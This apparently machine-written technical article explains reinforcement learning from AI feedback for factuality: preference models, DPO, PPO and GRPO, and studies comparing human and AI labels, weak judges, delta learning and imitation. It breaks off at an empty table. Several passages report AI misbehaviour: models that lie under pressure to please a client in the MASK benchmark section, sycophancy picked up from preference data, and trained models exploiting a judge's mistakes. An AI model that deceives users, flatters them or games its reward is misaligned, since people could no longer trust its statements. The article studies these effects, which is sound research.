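# Reinforcement learning from AI feedback for factuality: training a weaker language model on a stronger model's judgements

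## Training one model on another model's judgements

Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) trains a language model using another model's judgements of its answers instead of a person's. The trained model writes the answers, and its weights change during training. The judge is the model that labels or scores the answers, together with any search tool or reference text it can use. Developers first used RLAIF to make models less harmful. When they use it for factuality, the goal is a model that makes fewer false statements, and the judge is usually a more capable model or one that can look things up.

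In pretraining, a language model learns from a very large body of text to assign probabilities to each possible next token (a word or part of a word). It can produce a falsehood as fluently as a fact. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a leading open model at the time, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong. The researchers argue that birthdays follow no pattern, so a model cannot work out one it has not learned. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text occur there exactly once, their theory predicts errors on at least a fifth of birthday questions after pretraining. Later training often fails to fix this, because most benchmarks give a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know", so a guess never scores worse.

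People can check a model's answers to provide training data, but they work slowly. *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) cites figures from Min and colleagues showing that professional fact-checkers took about 9 minutes to check one machine-written biography of a well-known person, and that checking 505 biographies cost about 2,000 US dollars. Reinforcement learning can need far more than 505 verdicts. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on training a model to do mathematics, used roughly 144,000 training questions and sampled 64 answers to each. One pass through those questions produces about nine million answers, which would take some 1.4 million hours to check at nine minutes each.

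### From two answers to a training signal

Suppose we ask a model "Who is Yo-Yo Ma?" twice. It first answers "Yo-Yo Ma is a cellist born in Paris", which is true. It then answers "Yo-Yo Ma is a flutist born in Paris", where the only error is the instrument.

Supervised fine-tuning, the simplest method, raises the probability of each token in an example answer. A developer who already has the cello answer can train on it directly, but can't use the flute answer at this stage. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models, started with supervised fine-tuning and then used comparisons. Contractors ranked four to nine answers to the same prompt, and every pair within a ranking became a training example. Each preference pair consists of a prompt, two answers and a label for the better one.

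The label gives an order and no score. To get from one to the other, most methods assume the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It supposes that every answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden score $r(x,y)$, and that the chance of the winner $y_w$ beating the loser $y_l$ depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$p(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_w)}}{e^{r(x,y_w)}+e^{r(x,y_l)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)$$

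Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the cello answer scores 2 and the flute answer scores 0, the cello answer wins 88% of the time. Adding 5 to both scores would not change that percentage.

A reward model is a network that estimates this hidden score. Usually it is a copy of the fine-tuned language model with a new final layer that outputs a single number, and its training minimises $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$ over all the labelled pairs. Afterwards it can score answers that no judge has ever seen, which is its attraction and also its risk. The trained model then learns to produce high-scoring answers without moving too far from where it began:

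$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

In this formula $\pi_\theta$, the policy, is the trained model treated as a probability distribution over answers, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy from before this stage. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much the two differ. To estimate it, we sample many answers from the trained model, divide each answer's probability under that model by its probability under the frozen copy, and average the logarithms of these ratios. The result is zero when the two models agree, and it grows as the trained model favours answers that the frozen copy would rarely have given. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly training penalises this divergence. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons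 for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only on answers similar to those it was trained on, and without the penalty the trained model may collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

This objective has an exact solution, in which the ideal policy is the frozen copy with every answer reweighted by its reward:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

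Suppose the frozen copy gives the cello answer a probability of 20% and the flute answer 30%. With a reward of 2 for cello, 0 for flute and $\beta=1$, the odds of cello against flute go from 2:3 to about 5:1. An answer that starts with zero probability stays at zero whatever its reward, and one that starts with a tiny probability needs an enormous reward to become likely. So reward can make answers more likely if the trained model already produces them occasionally, but it has little effect on other answers.

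Rafailov and colleagues used the same solution to do away with the reward model. Solving it for $r$ expresses the reward through the policy itself, and the one term that is hard to compute cancels when two rewards are subtracted. What remains is the loss of direct preference optimization (DPO):

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

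Each training step raises the probability of the cello answer and lowers that of the flute answer, with a weight that shrinks once the model ranks the two correctly. A version without this weight made models degenerate. The opening words "Yo-Yo Ma is a" appear in both answers and cancel out, so the step raises "cellist" relative to "flutist". Most real pairs differ in more than one claim. When two biographies each contain thirty claims, a single label applies to all their sentences, true and false.

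DPO usually learns offline, from a fixed set of judged answers, while an on-policy method samples and judges new answers during training. *DeepSeekMath* compared the two approaches on mathematics by fine-tuning a small model on its own correct answers, sampled either from the starting model or from the current version of the model. The results were similar at first, but later in training, sampling from the current version gave clearly better results. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, describe a similar problem with reward models, which become "stale" once the trained model's answers no longer resemble those the reward models learned from. They propose letting the judge score each new answer directly.

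For years the standard on-policy algorithm was proximal policy optimization (PPO), from *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). It gives each token $t$ an advantage $\hat{A}_t$, which estimates how much better the outcome was than expected, and it then maximises

$$\min\big(\rho_t \hat{A}_t,\;\mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\big)$$

where $\rho_t$ is the token's new probability divided by its old one. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.2 and the cello answer did well, the token "cellist" gains from becoming up to 1.2 times as probable in one round of updates, and nothing from going further. The expectation comes from a second network, the value function, which is typically about as large as the trained model and correspondingly expensive.

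Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* introduced, drops the second network. It samples a group of $G$ answers to the same prompt and uses their average reward as the expectation:

$$\hat{A}_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Every token of answer $i$ receives the same $\hat{A}_i$. Let $C_{i,t}$ be PPO's clipped term for token $t$ of answer $i$, with $\hat{A}_i$ as the advantage. The full objective averages this term over the tokens of each answer, then over the answers in the group, and subtracts the KL penalty:

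$$\underset{\text{answers } i}{\mathrm{mean}}\Big(\underset{\text{tokens } t}{\mathrm{mean}}\; C_{i,t}\Big)-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}$$

If four attempts at the Yo-Yo Ma prompt produce one cello answer with reward 1 and three flute answers with reward 0, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The cello answer then has an advantage of about +1.73, and each flute answer has one of about −0.58. If all four attempts produce "flutist", the rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from the group. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) uses a variant of GRPO that discards any group whose answers are all right or all wrong.

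Some details of the training method have changed since 2024. The original formula averages within each answer first, but according to *PrAg-PO* (2026), most training libraries now average over all the tokens in a group, which gives long answers more weight. *Reasoning Curriculum* and *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) leave out the KL penalty. Both papers reward the model for matching a known solution, and that check stays just as accurate however far the model drifts. Leaving out the penalty is harder to justify when the reward comes from a fallible judge.

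### What counts as factual

Factuality is a statement's agreement with the world. A training program can't check statements against the world directly, so in practice factuality means agreement with some trusted body of evidence. Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) insist in *HalluLens* that this standard must lie outside the model, and add that it can be hard to define and even controversial.

Faithfulness is agreement with a given source text, whether or not that text is true. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that summarised a news article about a London mayoral election and added the year, 2016. The addition was factual but unfaithful, because the year was right but did not appear in the article. Conversely, if someone vandalises an encyclopedia page to say that Yo-Yo Ma is a flutist, an answer that repeats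 the claim is faithful to the page but false. A judge that compares answers with Wikipedia measures faithfulness to Wikipedia, and it measures factuality only as far as Wikipedia is correct and complete. A claim that the judge marks "supported", meaning backed by its evidence, can therefore still be false.

People often use "hallucination" for more than one of these ideas. Bang and colleagues reserve it for output that conflicts with the input or with the model's training data. If a model trained on text up to September 2023 says in late 2024 that Tokyo hosted the latest Summer Olympics, its answer is outdated and factually wrong, but it is not a hallucination by their definition.

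A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, about 70% of the answers to which it gives a 70% chance of being right are right. A calibrated model can still give false answers. If a model spreads its probability for a stranger's birthday evenly over 365 days, it is perfectly calibrated, but any date it outputs is almost certainly false.

Honesty compares a statement with what the speaker believes. The InstructGPT researchers saw no way to read a model's beliefs and measured truthfulness instead. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) treats the answer that a model gives consistently to neutral questions as its belief, and counts a lie when the model contradicts that answer under pressure. A model that consistently answers "flute" and also writes "flute" in a press release is honest but mistaken, while one that answers "cello" to neutral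 questions and writes "flute" to please a client is lying. Across 27 models available by early 2025, those trained with more computation tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). A judge given only the statement and the evidence cannot distinguish a lie from a mistake, and a factuality reward penalises both alike.

### Putting a model in the labeller's place

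The formulas above apply whether people or models supply the labels. In December 2022, Anthropic researchers used a model to supply some of them in *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022). Their method has two stages. In the supervised stage, a model criticises and rewrites its own harmful answers, then learns from the rewrites. In the reinforcement-learning stage, the model produces two answers to a prompt, and a feedback model sees them as options (A) and (B) of a multiple-choice question, along with one of 16 written principles picked at random. The probabilities that the feedback model gives to the two options become the label. The researchers trained a reward model on 182,831 of these comparisons and 135,296 human ones, then used ordinary reinforcement learning. The AI labels covered only harmlessness, while people labelled helpfulness, and none of the principles involved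 checking facts.

AI feedback differs from imitation, in which a stronger model, the teacher, writes the answers and the weaker one learns to reproduce them. If a teacher writes the cello answer, the weaker model is trained on text that contains the fact. A judge's verdict on a preference pair provides only one bit of information, which is whether the judge prefers the first or second of two answers the trained model wrote itself. Lee and colleagues describe training a reward model on AI labels as a form of distillation, the usual name for copying one model into another, but their reward model learns how the labeller ranks answers, not how it would write them.

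Sometimes the judge and the trained model are the same. In one experiment on helpful dialogue, Lee and colleagues trained a model on scores from its own starting version, and human raters preferred the result to the starting version. Self-judging is harder for facts, since a model that has learned an error may well judge it to be correct. Tian and colleagues tested a form of self-judging in which the model answers the same factual question 20 times and the most common answer's share of the total is used as its truth score. This method gives low scores to guesses that vary from one attempt to the next, but it gives a high score to any error that the model repeats every time.

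Rewards can also come from a fixed rule instead of a model's judgement. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO*, for instance, checks solutions to mathematical problems against stored answers. A rule for the Yo-Yo Ma prompt might search for the string "cellist", but it would accept "Yo-Yo Ma is not a cellist" and reject "Yo-Yo Ma plays the cello". A full biography would need hundreds of such rules. Judging open-ended factual writing requires reading it, which is why the judge is a language model.

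Researchers often call the judge model "stronger", which can refer to several separate advantages. One is that the judge may have stored more knowledge, since larger models tend to retain more of the rarer facts. Lee and colleagues, for example, mostly used Google's PaLM 2 Large to label answers for the much smaller PaLM 2 Extra-Small.

A judge model with access to evidence can be effective without being larger than the model it helps train. Tian and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to split each answer into separate claims, then used a fine-tuned Llama model with 7 billion parameters, no larger than the models in training, to judge each claim. The judge was given the relevant Wikipedia article, so it needed to interpret the text correctly but had little need to recall facts. Its judgements are therefore only as good as the article, and obscure subjects may not have one.

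Another advantage is that the judge can use more computation for each verdict. Bai and colleagues found that large models picked the better of two answers more accurately when they wrote out their reasoning first, and that averaging over five such attempts improved accuracy slightly further. Their 438 test questions concerned helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, which a judge can mostly assess from the text it is given. Longer reasoning is unlikely to help a judge check a fact it has never encountered, such as a person's birthday.

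The last advantage is that checking is often easier than writing. Kalai and colleagues make this precise by showing that any language model can be turned into a classifier of valid and invalid statements, and that the model's error rate in writing is at least about twice that classifier's error rate in checking, apart from correction terms that are small in the cases of interest. The same theorem explains the wrong birthdays. Where facts follow no pattern and the training text lacks them, the classifier fails too, and the writing errors follow from its failure. The result therefore doesn't show that a model can safely judge another of its own size. A judge with no better memory than the trained model, and nothing to consult, can expose an inconsistency or a claim that conflicts with something it has stored, but it can only guess at a date of birth it never learned.

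## Replacing human annotators with a stronger model

The most direct comparison of human and machine labels is still the one Lee and colleagues at Google first reported in 2023. They trained one model on preferences from people and another on preferences from a larger model, kept the rest of the procedure nearly the same, and asked people which answers they preferred. The three tasks were summarising Reddit posts, giving helpful replies in a conversation, and giving harmless ones. None of these tasks tests knowledge of the world, but the experiments show how a model's judgements become a training signal and how much the strength of the judging model affects the result.

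### From a judge's opinion to a reward

For summaries, the judge's prompt starts with a description of the task, sometimes followed by worked examples. The post and two candidate summaries come next, and the prompt ends with "Preferred Summary=" so that the natural next token is "1" or "2". With the short description, the judge only has to say which summary is better. The detailed description defines coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality. Under its definition, a summary is accurate if its facts match the post, so accuracy here means faithfulness to the post rather than factuality.

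The setting that worked best for summaries also asks the judge to reason. The researchers first replace the ending with a request to compare the two summaries and explain which is better. They then add the judge's explanation to the prompt, restore the original ending, and read off the log-probabilities $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ that the judge gives to the tokens "1" and "2". A softmax turns these into two probabilities that add up to one:

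$$P(\text{first is better})=\frac{e^{\ell_1}}{e^{\ell_1}+e^{\ell_2}}$$

One post in the paper comes from someone with anxiety who suspects a heart problem and whose parents won't let them use the family's medical insurance for a check-up. Suppose summary A includes only what the post says, while summary B adds that the writer is 20 years old, which the post neither states nor implies. Suppose also that A is shown first, and the judge gives "1" a log-probability of −0.25 and "2" one of −1.65 (the numbers are invented). The softmax then gives A a probability of 80%.

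The order of the summaries can sway the judge, so the researchers ask again with B first. If the log-probabilities are now −1.0 for "1" and −0.6 for "2", A gets 60%. The average over the two orders is 70%, so the label for the pair is (0.7, 0.3). If a judge put 90% on whichever summary came first, A would get 90% and then 10%, and the average of 50% would express no preference. Averaging cancels a pure position bias, but it can't recover the judgement the model would have made without that bias. PaLM 2 Large, the biggest judge in the study, chose the same position in both orders for 18% of pairs. PaLM 2 Extra-Small did so for 56%, and in nearly all of those it chose the second position.

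The reward model learns from the soft label directly. If $\Delta$ is its score for A minus its score for B, the loss on this pair is

$$-0.7\,\log\sigma(\Delta)-0.3\,\log\sigma(-\Delta)$$

This loss is lowest when $\sigma(\Delta)=0.7$, which corresponds to a gap $\Delta$ of about 0.85. With a hard label of "A wins", the loss would keep falling as the gap grew, and an uncertain judgement would push the two scores apart as strongly as a confident one. The model then trains on the reward model's scores using REINFORCE, an older and simpler policy-gradient method than PPO, with a KL penalty.

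Direct RLAIF leaves out the reward model. The judge sees one answer at a time and rates it from 1 to 10, and the researchers take the mean of the ten possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gives to each:

$$s(y\mid x)=\sum_{i=1}^{10} i\,P(i\mid y,x)$$

If the judge assigns probabilities of 20% to a score of 6, 50% to 7 and 30% to 8, the weighted mean is 7.1. The researchers rescale this to the range from −1 to 1, which gives about 0.36 if the rescaling is linear, and use it as the reward. The weighted mean separates answers that would both receive a 7 if the judge gave only its most probable score. For dialogue, the prompt asks for a single rating of helpfulness and honesty together, so a useful reply with one wrong date can get the same score as a less useful reply with no errors.

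### What the human raters preferred

PaLM 2 Large supplied the labels in the main experiment. The trained model and the reward model both started from PaLM 2 Extra-Small, and the baseline was the same small model with only supervised fine-tuning. Three people rated each of about 2,000 sets of answers. The table gives the win rates Lee and colleagues reported for summarization. A rate of 50% would mean raters had no preference.

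| Comparison | Win rate | Corrected for length |
|---|---|---|
| Labels from the large judge, against the baseline | 71% | 59% |
| Human labels, against the baseline | 73% | 61% |
| Labels from a judge of the trained model's size, against the baseline | 68% | 59% |
| Direct scoring by a judge of the trained model's size, against the baseline | 74% | 65% |
| Labels from the large judge, against human labels | 50% | 47% |

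Both kinds of feedback made summaries longer, from 132 characters on average to just over 160, and raters tend to prefer longer summaries. To correct for this, the researchers fitted a curve that predicts which of two summaries wins from the ratio of their lengths, and used it to estimate the win rate at equal length. They call this method imperfect. The correction removes more than half of the advantage over the baseline, but human and AI labels still perform about equally well.

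In helpful dialogue, raters preferred the model trained on AI labels to the baseline 63% of the time, and preferred the model trained on human labels to the baseline 64% of the time. For harmlessness, they rated each reply separately. They judged 88% of replies harmless from the model trained on AI labels, 76% from the model trained on human labels and 64% from the baseline.

AI labels were also much cheaper. At GPT-4's 2023 prices, labelling a pair of summaries in both orders cost about 6 US cents, compared with an estimated 67 cents for a person. The human estimate covers reading 304 words and choosing between two summaries, without looking anything up. Fact-checking takes a person far longer, and a judge that searches for evidence also costs more than one that only reads. So the ratio of more than ten to one doesn't apply directly to factual labels.

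While reading summaries side by side, the researchers noticed that the model trained on human labels sometimes invented details where the model trained on AI labels did not, as with the 20-year-old. They then had people rank summaries from the two models for accuracy, coverage and coherence on 70 examples, without knowing which model had written which. The scores did not differs significantly, but a sample of 70 could easily miss a moderate difference, so it remains unclear whether AI labels reduce invention. In one of the paper's examples, the model trained on AI labels makes the error instead. The post describes a computer bought for 5,000 kr and a monitor for about 2,000, and that model's summary combines them into a gaming PC for 7,000 kr, while the model trained on human labels gets both prices right.

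### Does the judge have to be stronger?

The case for a stronger judge requires that stronger models label more accurately, that training on more accurate labels produces a better model, and that the improvement extends to factual accuracy.

There is good evidence that stronger models label more accurately, at least when accuracy is measured by agreement with people. On summaries for which human annotators had a clear preference, PaLM 2 Extra-Small agreed with them 62.7% of the time, Small 73.8% and Large 78.0%, compared with 50% for guessing. In earlier work, human annotators agreed with each other 73–77% of the time on this dataset, so by this measure the largest model was about as reliable as another person.

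Agreement is still an imperfect guide to whether a judge has understood the text. In one explanation published by Lee and colleagues, the judge rejects a summary for claiming that the writer's girlfriend has graduated from college, although the summary mentions her "lack of college graduation". In another, sampled with more randomness, the judge attributes a detail about a parasite to the wrong summary. Both judges had the whole text. Averaging over 16 sampled explanations lowered agreement from 78.0% to as little as 72.8%, whereas Bai and colleagues had found a slight benefit from averaging five.

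The link between better labels and a better trained model is weaker. In one experiment, the researchers trained two models that differed only in the prompt they gave the judge. One prompt produced labels that agreed with people 76.1% of the time, and the other 78.0%. Raters preferred the summaries from the model with the better labels in 59% of comparisons, or 55% after correcting for length. This seems a large gain for a difference of about two percentage points in agreement, but the reward model trained on the worse labels predicted human preferences on new pairs more accurately (77.9% against 74.2%). The researchers decline to generalise because they compared only two models.

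Label quality differed much more in the experiment with a same-size judge. Agreement with people fell by 15 percentage points when PaLM 2 Extra-Small did the labelling, but the trained model beat the baseline 68% of the time, against 71% with the large judge. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.07), and after correction for length both figures were 59%. The weaker labels probably worked nearly as well because a reward model fits one pattern to tens of thousands of labels, so random mistakes partly cancel out and a consistent preference for clear and complete summaries remains. If so, labels from a weak judge can train a model towards any quality that the judge recognises more often than not.

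Tao and Li (2025), in *Your Weak LLM Is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment*, tested a far smaller judge. They used OPT-125M, a model from 2022 with 125 million parameters, and first trained it on half of a public collection of human preferences about helpful and harmless dialogue. It then labelled the other half, and those labels trained larger models through DPO. For a trained model of 1.3 billion parameters, they compared several judges, using a large separate reward model to score the final answers:

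| Source of the labels | Score of the trained model's answers |
|---|---|
| OPT-125M | 4.84 |
| OPT-1.3B | 4.78 |
| Llama 3 8B | 4.91 |
| GPT-4, prompted only | 4.52 |
| People | 4.63 |

A judge with 125 million parameters did slightly better than GPT-4, but it had learned from tens of thousands of human choices in the same dataset, while GPT-4 had only a prompt. So a little human data can specialise a small judge. Even when people labelled only a sixteenth of the data, the judge nearly matched human labels. The result doesn't show that a weak model can judge well without such training.

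These scores also don't measure factuality. The small judge disagreed with the human label on about 39% of pairs, mostly pairs of similar quality. Where judge and human agreed, the reward model scored the chosen answer 2.27 points higher on average. Where they disagreed, it scored the judge's choice 0.36 points lower. Factual errors often produce such close pairs. Two answers that differ only in saying "cellist" or "flutist" are equally fluent and polite. A judge that is reliable only when one answer is plainly better will be least reliable on these pairs. Weak judges also make more mistakes that the trained model can exploit, and none of these comparisons involved enough training to show how much harm that would do.

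### Preference pairs without a judge

If the judge's strength matters so little, a judge may be unnecessary. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) had two small models from the same family answer the same prompts, and always marked the larger model's answer as better. They call the approach delta learning, after the difference in quality between the two answers. They claim that a model can learn from this difference through preference training even when both answers are worse than those it already produces.

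A toy experiment isolates the effect. Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model from Meta, wrote an average of 5.9 bold section headings per answer. Training it to imitate answers with three headings reduced this to 4.4. The researchers then used DPO to train the model to prefer answers with three headings to answers with two. It then averaged 81.1 headings, turning almost every word into one. Reversing the preference cut the average to 1.1. Imitation moves a model towards the example, but preference training moves it in the direction of the difference between the two answers, which may take it well past the preferred one.

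For a realistic test, Geng and colleagues used Tülu 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Its developers had collected answers from strong models to 271,000 prompts and had GPT-4o score them, at a cost of about 10,000 dollars. The researchers kept the prompts and the 8-billion-parameter starting model, but paired answers from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 3B with answers from the 1.5B version. Training on these pairs raised the model's average over 11 benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.4, compared with 63.0 for training on the original data.

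Model size was a fair substitute for a judge's labels here. GPT-4o's labels for the same pairs favoured the larger model's answer 80.5% of the time, and training on them gave an average of 62.9. Across 21 pairings of Qwen models, gains grew with the difference in quality up to about 0.55 on a five-point scale, then levelled off. Pairing the 72B model with the 32B or 14B model made the trained model worse. Both answers in those pairs were much better than anything the trained model could write, and the researchers suspect that training lowered the probability of the good behaviour in both.

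They also prove a version of the claim for a simple classifier. Each model is a direction in a space of many dimensions, and its accuracy depends on the angle between that direction and the true one. Let $\alpha_c$ and $\alpha_r$ be the cosines of this angle for the models that produce the chosen and rejected labels, and $\alpha_0$ the cosine for the model in training. Training can improve the model if

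$$(\alpha_c-\alpha_r)(1-\alpha_0^2)\;>\;\alpha_0\,E$$

where $E$ measures how far the errors left over in the difference between the two labelling models point the same way as the trained model's own error. With $\alpha_c=0.4$, $\alpha_r=0.2$ and $\alpha_0=0.8$, both labelling models are much worse than the trained one. The left side is still 0.072, so training helps as long as $E$ stays below 0.09. In a space of many dimensions, unrelated errors are almost at right angles, and $E$ is close to zero.

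That last step is doubtful for factual mistakes, because language models learn from overlapping collections of web text, and all three models may have learned the same popular misconception. Training can also push a model from six headings to eighty because it already knows how to write a heading, but pushing it to be more accurate won't teach it a birthday it never learned.

At least one major open release has since used the method. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a later model family from the same institute, describes a preference dataset for reasoning based on the idea. The developers took answers that no longer worked as training material and paired them with even worse ones, which restored a useful contrast.

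In October 2026, Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues, in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, challenged the claim that two models are enough. If the same model always writes the preferred answer, all its habits become clues to the label, whether or not they have anything to do with quality. Suppose the larger model uses bullet points in a share $p_c$ of its answers and the smaller one in a share $p_r$. A rule that looks only at bullet points then identifies the preferred answer with accuracy

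$$\tfrac12+\tfrac12\,|p_c-p_r|$$

With shares of 80% and 20%, the rule is right 80% of the time. More data from the same two models doesn't help, because bullet points still correlate with the label. If many models contribute answers and a judge ranks them, a model that often uses bullet points wins some comparisons and loses others, so bullet points predict the label much less well. They keep some predictive value if good models tend to use them more.

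In their experiments on several older open models, pairs from Qwen3 4B and 0.6B gave smaller gains than the original judge-ranked data or made the models worse. On average, a small OLMo 2 model gained 4.8 points from the judge-ranked data and lost 0.14 from the Qwen3 pairs. On TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions, it gained 4.53 points from the judge-ranked data and 0.34 from the Qwen3 pairs. Using more models to write the answers, still without a judge, made up part of the shortfall for most of the models tested, so at least some of the gain usually credited to the judge comes from the variety of answers.

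These results conflict with those of Geng and colleagues, who used a single pair of models to match the results of judge-ranked data on two different starting models. The two studies trained different models and used mostly different pairs, and neither paper establishes which difference explains the conflict. Preference data can also transfer traits other than style. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that a trained model can pick up a habit of agreeing with the user from preference data on neutral subjects.

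### Does imitation do as well?

Another objection is that if GPT-4 can judge which of two answers is better, it can also write the answer, so developers could train the weaker model on GPT-4's answers instead of its judgements. Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, argue that published gains from AI feedback came largely from using a stronger model as the judge than as the teacher. Developers had first trained their models to imitate GPT-3.5 and then used GPT-4 to judge their answers.

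Zephyr, a well-known open model from 2023, is an example. It was trained first on conversations generated with GPT-3.5, then on UltraFeedback, a large dataset in which GPT-4 scored answers from many models.

To test the argument, Sharma and colleagues took about 46,000 prompts from ShareGPT, a collection of user conversations with ChatGPT, and used them to train several open models in different ways. In the feedback condition, a model learned to imitate GPT-3.5 on 10% of the prompts, then learned from GPT-4's preferences on the rest through DPO. In the imitation condition, it learned to reproduce GPT-4's answers to all the prompts. They scored the models on AlpacaEval, where a judge compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of an older GPT-3 model. GPT-4 was also the judge in this test, which should have favoured the feedback condition.

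Feedback from GPT-4 raised the win rate of most models by more than 10 points over imitating GPT-3.5, but simply imitating GPT-4 did as well or better for all of them. When GPT-4 was both teacher and judge, the feedback stage added little or nothing. The pattern was the same when Anthropic's Claude replaced GPT-4. With PPO instead of DPO, feedback added at most 3.4 points, although the authors suspect that their small computing budget limited PPO's results.

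They illustrate one possible reason with a simulation. An imaginary model can choose among 100 answers ranked from worst to best. The weak model mostly picks answers around the 40th percentile, and the strong one picks answers around the 80th. Imitating the strong model moves the weak model straight to the 80th percentile. Feedback moves it only towards the best answers in its own samples, which are seldom that good. The exact solution in Rafailov and colleagues' paper implies the same limit.

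Poor samples are only part of the explanation, because the starting model mattered more than which model wrote the answers the judge compared. When the researchers swapped preference data between two open models, the stronger Mistral 7B reached a win rate of 68.5% on data from the weaker Llama 7B, close to the 71.1% it reached on its own data. Llama 7B stayed below 48% with either set.

The authors allow that feedback could overtake imitation if the trained model's samples included better answers and the labels were good, and they suggest using feedback for goals other than following instructions, such as safety. Later results answer part of the objection, though not all of them were meant as replies to it. Geng and colleagues raised their trained model's score on AlpacaEval 2, the successor to this test, from 12.2 to 36.1 without a strong judge, so a gap between judge and teacher cannot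 explain the gain. They also found that preference training on answers from a 3B model raised the 11-benchmark average more than imitating answers from a 72B model did.

However, their starting model had already imitated human experts and GPT-4o, so more imitation may have had little left to add. If so, the two studies are partly compatible, because imitation can be an efficient first step and preferences can still add something afterwards. Their results still differ on how much preferences add, since Sharma and colleagues found almost no further gain after imitation of GPT-4.

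A tie on AlpacaEval would not show equal factuality, because the test scores answers by a judge's preference, and a confident false answer can score well. Imitation also poses a particular risk to factuality, since copying facts that the weaker model has never learned can teach it to make unsupported claims.

### Effects on truthfulness and recall

Few experiments in this literature measured whether the improvement extends to facts, so that claim has the least support. The largest reported reductions in false statements come from models that describe images. In *RLAIF-V* (2024), feedback from open models cut the rate at which two such models mentioned objects that were not in the picture by 80.7% and 76.8% from their starting rates. In the larger version, with 12 billion parameters, the same model served as the judge and the starting point for training, and the trained model made fewer errors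 on several tests than GPT-4V, OpenAI's image model of the time. This shows that a judge can help without being stronger than the model it trains. But this judge checks statements against a picture that contains all the evidence it needs, and a judge reading a biography without a reference text has no comparable evidence.

For text, benchmark scores give some indication of how general-purpose preference data affects models. Geng and colleagues report results on TruthfulQA and on PopQA, a set of short questions about people, places and works, many of them obscure. The first four rows below share one starting model, and the last two share another.

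| Training data | TruthfulQA | PopQA |
|---|---|---|
| None (Tülu 3 starting model) | 46.8 | 29.6 |
| Tülu 3 preference data, strong answers scored by GPT-4o | 56.1 | 30.3 |
| Pairs from two small Qwen models, labelled by size | 57.7 | 31.7 |
| The same pairs, labelled by GPT-4o | 62.4 | 31.5 |
| None (OLMo 2 starting model) | 48.6 | 23.6 |
| OLMo 2 preference data | 56.0 | 23.5 |

TruthfulQA scores rose by between 7 and 16 points, while PopQA scores stayed within about 2 points of their starting values. This makes sense because a model often knows enough to reject the popular myths in TruthfulQA, and preference training can make it less inclined to repeat them. PopQA requires the model to recall obscure facts, such as where a little-known politician was born, and the preference data added few of these.

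The two rows of Qwen pairs are also the cleanest comparison of a strong judge with none, since only the labels differ between them. Compared with always preferring the larger model's answer, using GPT-4o's labels gave results half a point worse on average over all 11 benchmarks, but 4.7 points better on TruthfulQA. This single TruthfulQA comparison suggests that a strong judge may help truthfulness more than average scores imply. On PopQA, GPT-4o's labels made no visible difference.

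## Scoring a text claim by claim

A single preference label is a poor measure of a long answer's factuality. In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) counted about 35 separate pieces of information in the average ChatGPT biography and found that 40% of sentences mixed supported and unsupported information. A judge comparing two such biographies has to check about 70 statements at once, with no instructions for weighing them. Suppose one biography has one error in 10 claims and the other has four in 40. The error rates are equal, but the short biography has fewer errors and the long one has more correct facts. The instruction to pick the more factual answer doesn't settle which should win, so the judge may choose based on fluency or length.

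Claim-by-claim scoring replaces this one large question with many small ones. A language model splits the answer into atomic claims, short statements that each give one piece of information and make sense on their own. The scorer then looks for evidence on each claim, a judge decides whether the evidence supports it, and a formula combines the verdicts. For example, "Yo-Yo Ma is a flutist born in Paris" becomes the unsupported claim that he is a flutist and the supported claim that he was born in Paris. A single verdict on the whole sentence would reject the true birthplace along with the false instrument.

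Three such scorers recur in the research. FActScore was built for biographies. SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator of 2024, extended the idea to other subjects by searching the web. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) followed later that year and was designed for answers that mix facts with advice, opinion or examples.

| Step | FActScore | SAFE | VeriScore |
|---|---|---|---|
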